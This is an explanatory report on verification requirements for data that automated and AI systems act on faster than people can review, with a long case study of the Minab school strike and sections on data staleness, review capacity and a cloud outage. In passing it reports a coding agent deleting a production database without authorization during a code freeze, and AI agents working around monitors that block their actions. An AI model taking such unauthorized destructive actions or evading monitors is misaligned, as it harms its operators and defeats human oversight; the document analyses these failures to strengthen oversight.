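# Verification Requirements for Data Feeding AI Systems That Act Faster Than Human Review

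## What it means for a system to outrun human review

Some automated systems act on data, or queue decisions for a person to approve, faster than anyone can check the data. An air-defence weapon may have seconds to fire at an incoming missile. A trading program places orders in a fraction of a second, and AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools) can work through thousands of operations while the people responsible for them sleep. If such a system reads a false or outdated record, it can act on the error before a person has seen it.

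Data verification means checking that the data a system acts on are true, current and from the stated source. For most of history people did this themselves, as when a clerk called back to check or a pharmacist queried a prescription. When a machine acts too fast for people to check its data, someone has to decide in advance what requirements the data must meet before the machine may act, and what the machine should do when the data fail to meet them.

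### From an observation to an action

In a hypothetical hospital case, a patient weighs 70 kilograms and needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 350 milligrams in total. The scale shows pounds, and the nurse types its reading of 154 into a field meant for kilograms. Dosing software multiplies 154 by 5 and recommends 770 milligrams, a clinician approves it, and a pump delivers more than twice the right dose.

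The weight passes through five steps, and a check can sit at any of them.

| Step | What happens | A check that fits here |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The nurse reads the scale | A second weighing on another scale |
| Record | The nurse types the number into the chart | A plausibility check: an automatic test of whether a value is possible, given limits and recent values. A jump from 71 to 154 in a month fails it |
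| Input | The dosing software fetches the number | A test of how old the number is and where it came from |
| Recommendation | The software proposes 770 mg | A clinician looks at the patient as well as the screen |
| Action | The pump delivers the drug | A hard block, which stops any dose above a set maximum outright |

The software works correctly. Model testing checks whether a system turns good inputs into good outputs, so engineers could test the software on a thousand patients of known weight and get a thousand correct doses. Reviewing the output is little better at catching a wrong input, because the clinician sees 154 kilograms, 5 milligrams per kilogram and 770 milligrams, and the arithmetic is correct.

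*Don't Trust. Verify* (Rochia, 2026) similarly distinguishes review from verification: a reviewer judges whether an output is acceptable, while a verifier examines the inputs and process behind it. This is an opinion column about AI-written analysis, and its idea of verification extends beyond data to the model's assumptions and whatever the vendor has stopped the model from producing. But its remark that reviewers under time pressure end up judging whether the answer looks plausible fits the clinician well.

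A closer look at the screen may not help, for a more general reason. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if two situations leave the same record but call for different verdicts, a checker who reads only that record must get one of them wrong. Adding more checkers who read the same record doesn't change this. Their proposition concerns whether an AI system has drifted from its goal, but they illustrate it with a data problem. A complete-looking bibliography entry could point to a real paper or to one that does not exist, and only a search of the literature can settle which. Similarly, the dosing screen looks the same for a patient who weighs 154 kilograms and a 70-kilogram patient whose weight was mistyped as 154. Software can catch the error if the chart holds last month's weight, but on a first visit someone has to weigh the patient again.

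A record can also have been true once and since become false. Data age is the time since someone or something last observed the fact, which may be far longer than the time since a program last copied or opened the record. If the nurse weighed the patient in March, a chart that the software opened this morning still holds a weight from March. The two times are easy to confuse because copying a record often gives it a new timestamp. This confusion also matters outside hospitals. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, came out of a fast targeting process working from old data.

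Actions then produce new records. The pump logs 770 milligrams for a 154-kilogram patient, and the next program to read the log finds two entries that agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) writes this loop as D<sub>t</sub> → AI<sub>t</sub> → A<sub>t</sub> → D<sub>t+1</sub>. The data at one moment feed the system's processing, which leads to an action, which becomes part of the data at the next moment. The paper concludes that controls on the starting data alone cannot govern the whole loop. It also insists on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A model that only gives a loan applicant a credit score is less dangerous than an agent that rejects the applicant and records the refusal by itself, because someone still has time to object after seeing the score.

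### Latency, volume and irreversibility

The decision window opens when the system makes a recommendation and closes when it is too late to stop the action. A system outruns review by latency when this window is shorter than the time a person needs to review the recommendation.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) granted that machines remain open to human criticism in theory, but argued that the criticism may arrive too late to do any good, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall. A working off switch does not solve this, because when a machine processes incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." People steer by feedback, and they can lose control for lack of information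 as well as for lack of strength. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient falls because they cannot feel where their limbs are.

Wiener concluded that if nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, its makers had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. The same reasoning applies to the machine's data, though Wiener did not develop it that way. Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist known for a checkers program that learned from play, replied in *Science* that September. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Even if Samuel is right, the data still needs to be verified, because the mistyped weight was one of the things put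 in.

Two decades later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that engineers install a computer because it can make decisions faster and account for more variables than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

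A system can also outrun review through volume, when each case leaves enough time for a check but there are too many cases. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock (which takes about 84 employees on forty-hour weeks) supply 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes a day, ignoring breaks. That allows 28.8 minutes per item if the system produces 1,000 items a day, but only 2.9 minutes if it produces 10,000.

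*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the condition for review to keep up as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer minutes each one needs, and C is the reviewer minutes available. Suppose 28,800 reviewer minutes are available each day and a proper check takes 20. Reviewers can then check all of 1,000 daily items, but only 1,440 of 10,000, or about 14%. If 1% of items contain an error and a proper check catches nine errors in ten, reviewers catch 9 errors a day and miss 1 at the lower volume. At the higher volume, if they check 1,440 items properly and approve the rest unchecked, they catch about 13 and miss about 87. Managers who count only caught errors would see the modest rise from 9 to 13, but not the much larger rise in missed errors.

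Reviewers could instead give every item only 2.9 minutes. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito devised the inequality for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit material, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The arithmetic is reliable enough, but how steeply quality falls with less time will differ between kinds of check, so the patent findings may not carry over to others.

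Hiring more reviewers provides limited relief when volume compounds. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year, doubling the review staff delays the point at which the load exceeds capacity by 2.6 years. Volume can also jump suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

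A backlog also delays review. In the example above, if reviewers insist on 20 minutes per item, the queue grows by 8,560 items a day, and after one day the newest item has almost six days of work ahead of it. Its decision window may close long before reviewers reach it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes this risk inside AI companies, where automatic monitors watch the work of AI agents and flag problems for people. Even when a flag is correct, the agents can keep working until a person steps in, and a surge of flags could overwhelm a small review team. Some monitors can block actions, but they generally block one at a time, and the agents keep looking for workarounds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, also includes oversight that becomes overloaded before people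 can intervene among the failures to plan for when several agents interact.

Military planners have recognized both problems for some time. The Pentagon's 2023 guidance on autonomous weapons exempts certain defensive systems from the senior-level review it requires for others. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the exempt systems include operator-supervised weapons that intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" against installations. A time-critical attack leaves operators too few seconds to evaluate it, and a saturation attack brings too many targets for them to evaluate at once.

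The last way human review can fail is that someone finds the error too late to undo the action. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, without authorization, during a freeze on code changes. Li and colleagues cite the case in arguing that checks have to come before irreversible actions. Decisions made at human speed can also rest on bad input, but they may be easier to reverse. In 2020, as Naito recounts, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of a major trial because of a paper whose data nobody could verify, and it could resume that arm later.

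Slow machines can also cause irreversible harm. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running at maximum productivity whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock, having learned too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had ample time to stop production but lacked the information that would have shown a reason to.

### In, on and over the loop

People who design oversight describe the reviewer's position relative to a loop, the machine's repeated cycle of taking in data and acting. A human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human over the loop sets the rules and reviews results in aggregate. The difference between the first two can be small, as a scale of automation levels on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, shows. At one level the computer acts "when and if the human approves", so it does nothing if the reviewer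 doesn't respond. At the next level it allows a limited time for a veto and acts if none comes.

Each position has a different weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues judge approval of each action to be the strongest control and the slowest, and they expect it to turn into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this worse. Watching from on the loop takes less effort but depends on reviewers staying alert, and their alertness fades. Review from over the loop can handle any volume but discovers harm to individuals late, which is tolerable only where someone can still repair it. They recommend combining the three according to the stakes.

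Moving people from in the loop to on the loop is attractive because it gives them more time for each item they review. If software flags one in ten of the 10,000 items, the 20 reviewers again have 28.8 minutes for each flagged item. But a false record that looks normal raises no flag. The automatic data checks therefore matter more after the move, because they determine which items people see.

The vocabulary varies enough between fields to mislead. In US military usage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "in the loop" covers weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected. That includes some "fire and forget" missiles, so the human's part may end at launch. The primer uses "out of the loop" for a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. "Over the loop", by contrast, refers to a job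 that a person still does. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

*Human Agency and Oversight* includes the 2019 definitions from the European Commission's expert group on AI. The group defined "in the loop" as a human's ability to intervene in every decision cycle, and added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. Darapaneni and colleagues go further for AI agents, calling human approval of every action in a long task impossible by construction.

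### Four kinds of requirement

If a person cannot check every record before the machine acts on it, rules have to do some of the checking beforehand. Freshness requirements set a staleness limit, the maximum age of data on which a system may act. Cross-checking requirements call for an independent source, one whose errors have different causes from those of the source it checks, so a second copy of the patient's chart would not qualify. Human oversight requirements specify what a reviewer must be able to see and stop, and how much time the reviewer must have. Limits on action restrict what the machine may do with data that are unchecked or have failed a check, and specify a fallback state in which it stops, holds, slows down or hands over to a person. Bainbridge gave the strictest version of such a limit, for processes that can fail within seconds. They need a reliable automatic response,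 whatever it costs, and nobody should build them if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

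## The Minab school strike: old data in a fast targeting process

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The governor of Hormozgan province said it hit at around 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Accused of Jaw-Dropping War Cover-Up* reports 156, including 120 children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 teachers killed, which add up to 182. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators cited at least 175 deaths and wrote that, if the reports are true, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty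 incident since 1991.

A preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible by March, but as of early July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). In October, the Pentagon was still withholding its full investigation, so most of what is public about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### How a school stayed on the target list

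The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard, according to CNN reporting summarized by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Reuters findings reported by Air Force Times.

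The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the military, nevertheless labeled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. CENTCOM officers used those data to create the strike coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times that investigators did not yet know who had failed to update the data, or why. The DIA had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a priority.

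At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine says that the analyst's concerns went unheeded and that the school continued to pass revalidation as a legitimate target. If those reviewers looked only at the database entry, repeating the review added nothing, as Li and colleagues' proof implies.

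The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, several years after the fence went up. The picture therefore probably already showed a separate building with its own entrances, while its label described the site as it had been before 2016. If so, newer imagery may not have been needed, because someone comparing the picture with the older label might have noticed the mismatch, as the analyst apparently did in 2019.

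The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), makes such mismatches likely because it dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

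### The warnings and the rush for targets

The targeting software warned users that its data were old. CNN reported on July 7 that senior commanders had approved strikes despite warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to 袁's summary, both MIDB and MARS indicated that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab reports that the alerts appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets. Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two sources gave the commanders' motive as "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

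The warning was a soft block, meaning that a user could override it. CNN's account rests on three anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. It is also unclear from the retellings how specific the warnings were. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, describes messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", which could mean one notice covering hundreds of entries. A commander who overrides a general notice takes a different kind of risk from one who overrides an alert about a particular building beside a naval base, and a fix for one problem might do little about the other.

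Analysts did refresh some of the records. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets in the final days before the war and for weeks after it began, 袁 writes, so analysts started with "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft. These posed the most direct threat to American forces, and because they move, an old position is useless. Many lower-tier records were still out of date when the bombing started, and a former naval building with a playground would have been near the bottom of the list. The ranking made sense for protecting American forces, but it was not based on how much harm an error would do.

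There should have been other chances to catch the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound was probably a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that the US has built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize. Human reviewers would normally look at such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this, or whether CENTCOM used target vetting, an optional step that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

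Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly rely on outdated imagery. But he also said the first imagery and intelligence on a target are only a starting point, and called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. On this view, the old imagery was an ordinary problem, and the strike went wrong because nobody did the routine follow-up work.

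American forces struck about a thousand targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. According to TechYes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that technology had raised American capacity from under a hundred targets a day to a thousand, and that large language models could raise it to five thousand. By the time Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, testified to the Senate in May, American forces had used 13,629 munitions.

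If re-vetting a target takes an analyst four hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thousand targets need 4,000 hours. A hundred analysts working twelve-hour days supply 2,400 hours in the two days before the strikes, enough to check 600 targets and leave 400 unchecked. In Naito's notation, V × L exceeds C. But the same analysts could have finished in less than a day and a half more, or commanders could have struck only the 600 targets that had passed.

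Planners partly created this shortage of time. Defenders have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but the school was a fixed building and had been a school for years. Nothing in the public reporting suggests that it had to be hit on the first morning.

### What Maven does

The argument centers on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Maven combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar and signals intelligence in one interface. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike packages, which can cut planning time from hours or days to minutes.

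Maven also includes Anthropic's language model, Claude, which scans and summarizes documents. Sources disagree about how close this comes to picking targets. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told the New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The two descriptions might refer to the same function, since a suggested site becomes a target only when an officer lists it.

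None of these reports establishes whether Maven suggested the building in Minab or displayed an entry that had been in the database for years. Albergotti's sources say the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, so it would be unlikely to have suggested an old fixed site. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces were using Maven in Iran.

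Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike. This formally keeps a human in the loop, but it is little evidence that the commander had current information or enough time to question what the system showed.

### Whether AI was to blame

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. By then, investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. Officials told the New York Times that the error was probably a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources said AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

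The available record gives good evidence of human error, since people classified the building and then failed to reclassify it. But human error is the whole explanation only if Maven played no part in moving the entry from an old list into a strike plan, and nobody outside the investigation can check that. The claim that AI would have caught the problem is also a little odd, because the military had AI at the time, and software that can compare images helps only if somebody runs it on the right target.

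In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) thinks the argument about AI distracts from the Pentagon's responsibility. She compares Minab to two American strikes in Afghanistan. The first killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the second killed 10 civilians in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The 2015 strike predates Project Maven, which shows that the military can hit the wrong building without it. Human Rights Watch (2026) also holds the military responsible, because it has a legal duty to take feasible precautions, and rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake".

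Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, described the strike differently in September. Their letter to the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence cites public reports of an AI targeting platform "relying on outdated geospatial data" at Minab, and asks inspectors general to investigate. Their account is true only if Maven processed the Minab entry and officers acted on its output. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not establish either of the failures they cite. The second is an aborted military interdiction, which allegedly relied on false AI-generated information that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed. Better record-keeping would not have prevented that failure, since a model may have invented the information rather than drawn on a record that was once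 accurate, as at Minab.

Critics' objections to the speed of targeting don't depend on Maven having chosen the school. "A chatbot did not kill those children," the technology historian Kevin Baker wrote in *The Guardian*, as quoted by TechYes. Baker blames the people who failed to update a database and the speed of the system that other people built. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warned that people may rely too much on such systems and fail to double-check them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 said that human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

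Tempo mattered only if the military would have been more likely to catch the error in a slower campaign. CNN's account supports this, because analysts were updating records and ran out of time before they reached the lower tiers. But the military also failed to correct the record during about seven quiet years after the analyst's note, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check this building.

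The public evidence best supports a combination of the human-error and tempo accounts, in which people left a false record in the database and, in the rush for targets, nobody rechecked it before the strike. It is unclear how much Maven contributed to the rush. Commanders might have demanded a thousand targets on the first day with any software, or only because Maven made that many possible. To settle this, investigators would need to know how the Minab entry reached the strike list, whether it passed through Maven, who approved it and how long they spent on it.

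The Pentagon's investigation may contain some of these answers. According to lawmakers whom Cohen cites, an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial version in April, and CENTCOM held on to it. Cohen's sources also say that leaders never ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from needing to examine failures going back years. Meanwhile, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with those involved, so lessons from the strike may not have reached the people still choosing targets.

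In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). CENTCOM also has few people to look for similar cases. Cooper testified in May that it had one active civilian casualty investigation, and an official told The Intercept that its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

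### What changed afterwards

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has added more open-source intelligence, such as public websites and maps, and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

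These changes suit the case well because the school was easy to find online, and an automatic comparison of its military label with its website should produce a flag. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative database, so if it flags a building and an analyst agrees that it is a school, someone still has to change the entry in MIDB or MARS. Otherwise the correction stays in one system and the error in another, as happened with the note in 2019, and the next user of the database gets the error.

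The strike required four things to go wrong, and the changes reach some of them better than others.

| Failure | What could have stopped the strike | What the reported changes do |
|---|---|---|
| A stale record | A DIA analyst reclassifies the building at any time after it became a school | Maven can flag the entry but cannot correct it |
| An unconnected correction | The 2019 note reaches the target database | Open-source checks may rediscover the fact, but the reports mention no link between the older tools and the database |
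| An overridden warning | A hard block keeps any target with unrefreshed data off the strike list | Refresh procedures are stronger, but the reports do not mention a hard block |
| Little time | Commanders strike fewer targets on the first day, or assign more analysts | Automatic checks save time, which commanders could spend on review or on more targets |

The overridden warning is the most troubling of the four because the military had already detected the problem. The databases showed that the records needed updating, and people with the authority to wait decided not to. Maven's new flags will mark more bad records than the old notices did, but if commanders can dismiss the flags as easily, a rush for targets could have the same result.

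## Timeliness: how old data may be when a machine acts on it

A hard block on old data might have kept the Minab school off the strike list, but someone has to choose the staleness limit. The limit has to apply to data age, but a record usually also carries several dates that refer to something else.

Suppose a nurse weighs a patient on March 1 and types the weight into the chart on March 3. Every night the hospital copies its charts to the database that the dosing software reads. On June 10 a clerk corrects the patient's phone number in the same chart, and on June 11 the software calculates a dose.

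| Quantity | What it measures | Value for the weight on June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Data age | Time since someone last observed the fact | 102 days |
| Delivery delay | Time between the observation and its arrival in the database | About 2 days |
| Update frequency | How often the database receives a new copy | Once a day |
| Time since last edit | Time since anyone changed the chart | 1 day |

A test of the last edit would pass this weight as a day old.

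Each fact has its own data age, so one chart can hold a weight from March and a phone number from yesterday. Only a new observation resets that age. If a nurse weighs the patient again, the age of the weight returns to zero even if the number is the same. A reviewer who rereads and approves the chart does not change the age of the data in it.

### How age builds up between updates

Communications engineers have studied data age because they must decide how often a sensor should report. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides, 2015) defines the age of information as the time since the last received update was generated. An early paper on the subject is Kaul, Yates and Gruteser's "Real-time status: How often should one update?" (2012), cited in *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018).

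If a sensor takes a reading every T seconds and each reading arrives D seconds after it is taken, the machine uses that reading until the next one arrives T seconds later. The age of its data therefore rises from D to D + T, then drops back to D, which forms a sawtooth when plotted over time. *Age Optimal Information Gathering and Dissemination on Graphs* (2019) defines average age as the time-averaged area under such a curve. Over one cycle, the area is a rectangle of D × T plus a triangle of T²/2, and dividing by T gives an average age of D + T/2.

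A satellite that photographs a site every 30 days, with two days of processing, supplies pictures that are 17 days old on average and 32 days old at worst. The worst case, which Costa and colleagues call the peak age, matters more for a staleness limit because a machine may act just before an update arrives. To keep data within a limit L at all times, a designer needs D + T ≤ L, where D is the processing delay and T is the time between updates.

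The delay D may not stay fixed, though. If a sensor sends a reading every second over a link that takes two seconds to carry each one, the readings queue up. After 100 seconds the machine is using a reading about 50 seconds old, and sending readings more often would make this worse. Costa and colleagues analyzed sources that can discard readings to avoid using the network for stale ones. If the sensor in this example keeps only its newest waiting reading, the machine's data are never more than five seconds old.

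### Deriving a staleness limit

When a quantity changes continuously, the data's maximum age is the tolerated error divided by the rate of change. If a collision-avoidance system can tolerate an error of 1.5 metres in the position of a car moving at 30 metres per second, the position data can be at most 1.5 ÷ 30 = 0.05 seconds (50 milliseconds) old. If delivery takes 20 milliseconds, the sensor has to take a reading at least every 30 milliseconds.

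This formula should use the highest plausible speed, since an average would leave the system out of tolerance whenever a car goes faster than that. Sensor error also uses up part of the tolerance. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, only one metre remains, and the limit falls to 33 milliseconds.

The limit can be much longer if the system also knows the car's velocity, because it can then extrapolate the car's position, and only changes in velocity cause errors. If the car never accelerates or brakes by more than 3 metres per second per second, the error after A seconds is at most ½ × 3 × A², which takes one second to reach 1.5 metres. But the longer limit would fail in emergencies, when drivers brake harder than that.

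Satellite navigation data become measurably less accurate with age. GPS satellites broadcast predictions of their position and clock, and ground controllers periodically upload new ones. According to *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, a textbook chapter hosted by Stanford, the error from the better clocks is within 0.75 metres 95% of the time just after an upload, and within 1.5 metres when the data are 24 hours old. For cesium clocks, the figures are 1.5 and 3 metres. An engineer who tolerates 1.5 metres of error at that confidence could use data from the better clocks for a day, but data from the cesium clocks only just after an upload. Russia's GLONASS does not broadcast the age of its data, so a receiver cannot apply such an age limit.

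Many facts change suddenly instead of drifting. If a barracks has become a school, allowing a margin of error won't correct a record that still calls it a barracks. For facts like this, a designer can limit the probability that the record is out of date. Suppose changes occur at a constant rate r, so that the chance of a change in any short time dt is r × dt. If the record's age A is divided into n equal intervals, the chance that nothing changes in any of them is (1 − rA/n)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−rA</sup> as n grows. The chance that the record is out of date is therefore 1 − e<sup>−rA</sup>.

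If records go out of date at an illustrative rate of 1% a year, a seven-year-old record has a 1 − e<sup>−0.07</sup> = 6.8% chance of being wrong, or about 68 in every 1,000. To keep the chance below 0.1%, someone must re-check each record about every 36 days. For 1,000 records, that is roughly 27 checks a day, or about 110 hours of work a day if each check takes the four hours assumed earlier for re-vetting a target. An organization that can't supply those hours has to shorten the list or openly accept a limit higher than 0.1%.

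Checking every 36 days keeps each record under the ceiling until its next check. If the ceiling applied only to the average across the list, the interval could be about twice as long, because records checked on a regular schedule are on average half as old as the oldest. But that weaker guarantee does little for the people affected by the oldest record.

An organization can estimate r by re-checking a random sample of old records. If 7 in 100 seven-year-old records are wrong, r is −ln(0.93)/7, or about 1% a year. The constant rate is a weak assumption because changes often come in clusters. A war or a company merger can make hundreds of records false in a week, and a rate estimated in quiet years would not reflect that. The formula also leaves out any error in the original observation.

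### Freshness checks that pass stale data

A freshness check can miss old data when copies of it receive new timestamps. Suppose a thermometer fails, but the device relaying its readings keeps sending the last value with a new timestamp every second. The updates arrive on schedule and pass every timestamp check, even though the temperature may be from last week.

The remedy is to record the observation time at the source and pass it along unchanged. In Costa and colleagues' model, each packet includes the time when the source took the sample. This works if the clocks at both ends agree and no later program overwrites the original time. When a record arrives without an observation time, the cautious default is to treat it as older than the limit.

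If a program is delayed after checking that its data are current, the data may change before it acts. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

A race condition of this kind took down much of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in October 2025, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. A component called the Planner regularly writes new plans that specify which addresses the name should point to. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, run independently and apply the plans.

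1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan last applied. It was.
2. Unusual delays then forced this Enactor to retry its updates at several addresses. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newer plans quickly and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but by now it was out of date.
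5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and so removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but the resulting failures in other services lasted until 2:20 p.m. on October 20.

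An age limit in minutes might not have prevented this. The old plan was harmful because a newer one had replaced it, which could have happened within seconds. When a source numbers its versions, comparing version numbers is a better test than checking the data's age.

The system that stores the plan also has to compare and write in one indivisible step, accepting a new plan only if its number is higher than the current one. If the Enactor had repeated its check before each address, the gap between check and action would have been shorter but would still have existed. Web services have a standard way to combine the two steps. A program sends back the version tag it last read, and the server refuses the change if the tag no longer matches. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect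 plans before switching it back on.

Physical actions can't always have such a step. A pump takes time to deliver a dose and a missile takes time to arrive, and the world can change in between. The staleness limit should therefore apply to the age the data will have when the action takes effect. If the limit is 50 milliseconds and the brakes need 15 to respond, a reading that is already 40 milliseconds old is too old to use, because it will be 55 milliseconds old when the brakes respond.

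### Numeric limits in aviation

Aviation has had a numeric rule for bad navigation data for years. *DFMC SBAS SARPs* (2018), a working paper of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), defines time-to-alert as the longest time allowed between a navigation system going out of tolerance and the equipment announcing it. The alert limit is the largest error allowed without an alert. ICAO's radio navigation standards, *Annex 10* (2018), set both according to what the aircraft is doing.

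| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time-to-alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route over a continent | 3.7 km | None | 5 minutes |
| Terminal area, near an airport | 1.85 km | None | 15 seconds |
| Non-precision approach (no vertical guidance) | 556 m | None | 10 seconds |
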